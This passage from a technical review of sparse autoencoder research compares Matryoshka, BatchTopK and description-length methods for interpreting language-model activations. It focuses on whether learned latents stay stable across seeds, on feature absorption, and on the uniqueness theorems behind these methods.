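In a similar experiment on a smaller model, Pythia-70M, two Ordered SAEs that started from the same seed but trained on different text had an agreement score of about 0.8 over the full dictionary. Wang and colleagues suspect that this is because the later latents barely moved from their starting values, so the score would reflect the shared seed rather than features that both SAEs learned. Paulo and Belrose raise the same concern about studies that match latents between layers in Gemma Scope, because every SAE in that collection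 started from the same seed.

There are two reasons to expect the Matryoshka loss to improve stability little. First, absorption leaves the parent's decoder direction unchanged, so preventing it would not raise a score based on decoders. Second, more than half of the latents in the published configuration are in the last group, where no prefix separates them, and these tend to be the rare latents that agree least. The early groups might well be more stable than an equal number of common latents in a BatchTopK SAE, but no one has made this comparison.

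### Keeping the latents that recur

*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* tries to build a reusable set of latents. It begins with a published Matryoshka SAE with about 65,000 latents for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, and then repeats four steps:

1. Score each latent in the shortest prefix by multiplying its activation by the rate at which the model's next-token loss changes along its decoder direction.
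2. Keep the smallest set of latents that accounts for 90% of the total score. This set is the core.
3. Copy the core's encoder directions into a new SAE, freeze them, and reset everything else to random values.
4. Train the new SAE with the core included in every prefix, then score again.

After seven rounds of training, the final core consisted of the 197 latents selected in both of the last two rounds, about 0.3% of the dictionary. This shows that a small set of encoder directions can remain useful when the rest of the SAE is retrained, but not that independent runs would find the same 197. The core latents' encoder directions stayed fixed between rounds, so they only had to be selected again. They were also exempt from BatchTopK during these rounds, so they did not have to compete with the other latents to be active.

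The decoder directions, however, started afresh each time, so a core latent kept its encoder direction but its decoder direction could change. The usual test, which compares decoder directions, might then count it as a different latent. A proper test of identity would run the whole procedure from several seeds and compare the final cores by encoder, decoder and activations.

### The same latent in slightly different sentences

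Even a latent that every training run finds may not behave consistently from one input to the next. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) tested this in *Beyond a Bag of Features* by adding up to five adjectives, one at a time, to each of 200 nouns. In an SAE on Gemma 3 270M, typically between 20% and 60% of the noun's latents switched off when adjectives came before it, even though a yellow shovel, for example, is still a shovel. The share grew with each adjective.

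Many of the losses were less drastic than they look. In the middle layers, about 60% of the lost latents were active when Bolik and colleagues applied the same SAE to an earlier layer. Of these, about 80% were near the activation threshold on the noun, so a small change in the activation may have switched them off. The adjective also changes what the model must predict next, and it could legitimately alter the noun's representation.

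Bolik and colleagues doubt that absorption, in which a "yellow shovel" latent replaces the one for "shovel", is the main cause, since the trends were broadly similar in Gemma's Matryoshka SAEs and in other kinds. This evidence is indirect because the Matryoshka loss only reduces absorption, but it suggests that retaining parent latents is not enough to make the set of active latents stable. An analyst who wants to know whether the model represents a shovel should not rely on a single latent being on.

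### What the theorems guarantee

There is one setting in which ordering a representation does give each unit a unique identity. A linear autoencoder has no sparsity rule and no more units than the data has dimensions. Ordinary training finds the best subspace, the one that captures the most variance, but any invertible remixing of the units gives the same reconstruction. Rippel, Gelbart and Adams (2014), in *Learning Ordered Representations with Nested Dropout*, replace the ordinary loss with an average over all prefixes:

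$$\sum_{b=1}^{K} p_b\,\Big\|\mathbf{x} - \sum_{i=1}^{b} z_i\,\mathbf{d}_i\Big\|_2^2$$

Here $z_i$ is the value of unit *i*, and $p_b$ is the probability of cutting the representation after unit *b*. Rippel and colleagues prove that if every $p_b$ is above zero and the decoder directions are perpendicular and have length one, the best solution is unique apart from signs. It consists of the principal components, the directions of greatest variance, in descending order.

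If a linear autoencoder has a prefix ending at every unit, the first prefix must contain the single best direction, the second must contain the best two, and so on, so the directions cannot be mixed. If no prefix ends between two units, their directions can be mixed. A linear autoencoder with the five prefix lengths of Bussmann and colleagues would therefore identify five nested subspaces but leave the directions within each group arbitrary.

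Even if the training objective has a unique solution, that solution may not match the true features. In the earlier example, where a child feature is present in 20% of its parent's cases, the single direction that reconstructs best is tilted from the parent towards the child. If we ignore centring, nested dropout would find this mixture as its first unit and another mixture as its second, and every run would find the same two. Training may also fail to reach the best solution. *Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually* (2020) reports that a version of nested dropout without random sampling fails to find it when there are many units.

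For sparse dictionaries with more latents than dimensions, Song and colleagues rely on an older uniqueness theorem. It requires that no two different codes with at most *k* active latents produce the same activation, which they call the spark condition. If two dictionaries satisfy it and both reconstruct a sufficiently varied set of data exactly with such codes, they must be the same apart from the order and scale of their latents. The theorem explains why agreement can be high in synthetic tests, but it doesn't cover SAEs for language models, for three reasons:

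- Real SAEs do not reconstruct exactly. Most of those compared above leave more than a tenth of the variance unexplained.
- The version that Song and colleagues use relies on $k\binom{m}{k}^2$ suitable codes for a dictionary of *m* latents. With 16,384 latents and 64 active, this number has more than 360 digits. Far fewer may be enough in practice, but the theorem does not promise it.
- The codes have to include enough different combinations of features, and a hierarchy rules some of these out.

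The third reason explains why absorption is possible. If "elephant" never occurs without "starts with E", the elephant direction never appears in the data without the direction for its parent, "starts with E". The two latents then reconstruct the activation exactly at every degree of absorption, as in the proof by Chanin and colleagues. Reconstruction and a limit on active latents therefore cannot determine the child latent's direction, so a further criterion is needed, such as the Matryoshka loss or the description length.

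Wang and colleagues claim to prove that if the true dictionary satisfies the spark condition and its features are ordered by frequency, every dictionary with the lowest possible nested-dropout loss has exactly the true directions in that order. This is hard to reconcile with feature hedging, where any positive weight on a prefix that lacks the child gives a tilted parent latent a lower loss than a clean one. The proof also assumes that any remaining error is correlated with the activity of the last latent, which need not be true. The claim is therefore not yet a secure counterpart to the result of Rippel and colleagues.

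### How the features depend on the settings

If the data do not determine a unique dictionary, the settings of each method help to decide which features appear. The examples worked out earlier show how:

| Method | Setting | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | Prefix sizes | Whether any prefix separates a parent from its child, and so whether the parent is protected from absorption |
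| Matryoshka | Prefix weights | How far the parent latent leans towards its children |
| MDL | Error tolerance | Whether the dictionary may drop the details that distinguish one child from another |
| MDL | Precision of values | Whether keeping a parent active costs more than it saves |
| MDL | Type of code | Whether absorbed latents need fewer bits (separate coding) or intact ones do (coding each child given its parent) |
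| MDL | Data | Whether two features coincide often enough to justify a third latent for both |

Some of these changes are small by the usual tests. When a child feature is present in 20% of the parent's cases, the parent latent points further towards the child if the child is in the last of five groups than if it is in the second. But the two versions of the parent latent have a similarity of 0.99, so any comparison across seeds would count them as the same. A change in prefix sizes that lets a parent become absorbed would also alter only the parent's activations, not its decoder direction.

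Changing the data can have a larger effect. In the earlier example of two features that are each active on 10% of tokens, two latents gave the shorter code if the features were independent, but three did if the features coincided on 8% of tokens. Minimizing description length would therefore select different dictionaries even if the network and its feature directions were identical. It also cannot distinguish two dictionaries with the same error and the same number of bits, which different seeds might produce for features in a shared plane. None of the seed comparisons includes dictionaries selected by description length, so how often such ties occur is unknown.

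### Three views of what a dictionary represents

On one view, the network has a definite set of features, and disagreements between dictionaries are errors that better methods will remove. According to Leask and colleagues, Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a wide enough SAE might find these true features. If this view is right, dictionaries trained with different seeds and sizes should agree more as objectives and training improve, and the remaining disagreements should have identifiable causes. Two findings support it: a random network yields almost no stable latents, and longer training increases the overlap between dictionaries. But in GPT-2 the share of unstable latents levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion training tokens, and Paulo and Belrose found that agreement falls as dictionaries grow. These results are evidence against ordinary SAEs but only weak evidence against the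 view, because its supporters already expect the ordinary objective to fail.

Leask and colleagues, like Paulo and Belrose, hold that the right dictionary depends on its purpose. Paulo and Belrose describe an SAE's latents as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activation space, and Leask and colleagues advise researchers to try several sizes on the task at hand. If they are right, no dictionary will be best at everything, and equally good dictionaries can have different latents, even with ideal training. Leask and colleagues found that the best size for classifying with a single latent varied between eight data sets. This fits their view, but the best size would also vary if the dictionaries were imperfect approximations to one true dictionary. Fel and colleagues provide a clearer case, because depth estimation needed a stricter error tolerance than image classification, and the tolerance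 affects which dictionary has the shortest code.

Song and colleagues argue that consistency should be a target in its own right, whether or not a canonical set of latents exists. If latents recur across seeds, other researchers can replicate findings and reuse labels, which makes even a non-canonical decomposition more useful. If they are right, agreement can rise without a loss of quality, and choosing settings for agreement will bring latents closer to the true features. In their synthetic tests, agreement and similarity to the true features rose together during training. Gerasimov and colleagues built a dictionary from latents that recur across seeds, and after brief retraining it reconstructed about as well as an ordinary one.

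Latents can be consistent across seeds and still be flawed, because an objective that rewards absorption does so whatever the seed. L1 SAEs have the most consistent latents in the GPT-2 comparison, but they reconstruct worst, and Chanin and colleagues found absorption in them too. Good latents can also be inconsistent. When Song and colleagues gave an SAE twice as many latents as there were features, its match to the true features was 0.95, but its agreement between seeds was only 0.77, because different runs used the spare latents differently.

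Researchers could test the Matryoshka loss more fairly by training Matryoshka and BatchTopK SAEs from many seeds at the same reconstruction error, then checking whether the general latents that recur across seeds also fire on exceptions such as "Lily". If true features exist and the loss helps to find them, the Matryoshka SAEs' early latents should recur more often than the BatchTopK latents and have fewer such gaps. If the dictionary instead depends on its purpose, changing the prefix sizes should produce different sets of latents that recur equally often and are equally useful for some task. If the latents agreed closely across seeds but had the same gaps in every run, consistency would be a poor target unless researchers also measured absorption.
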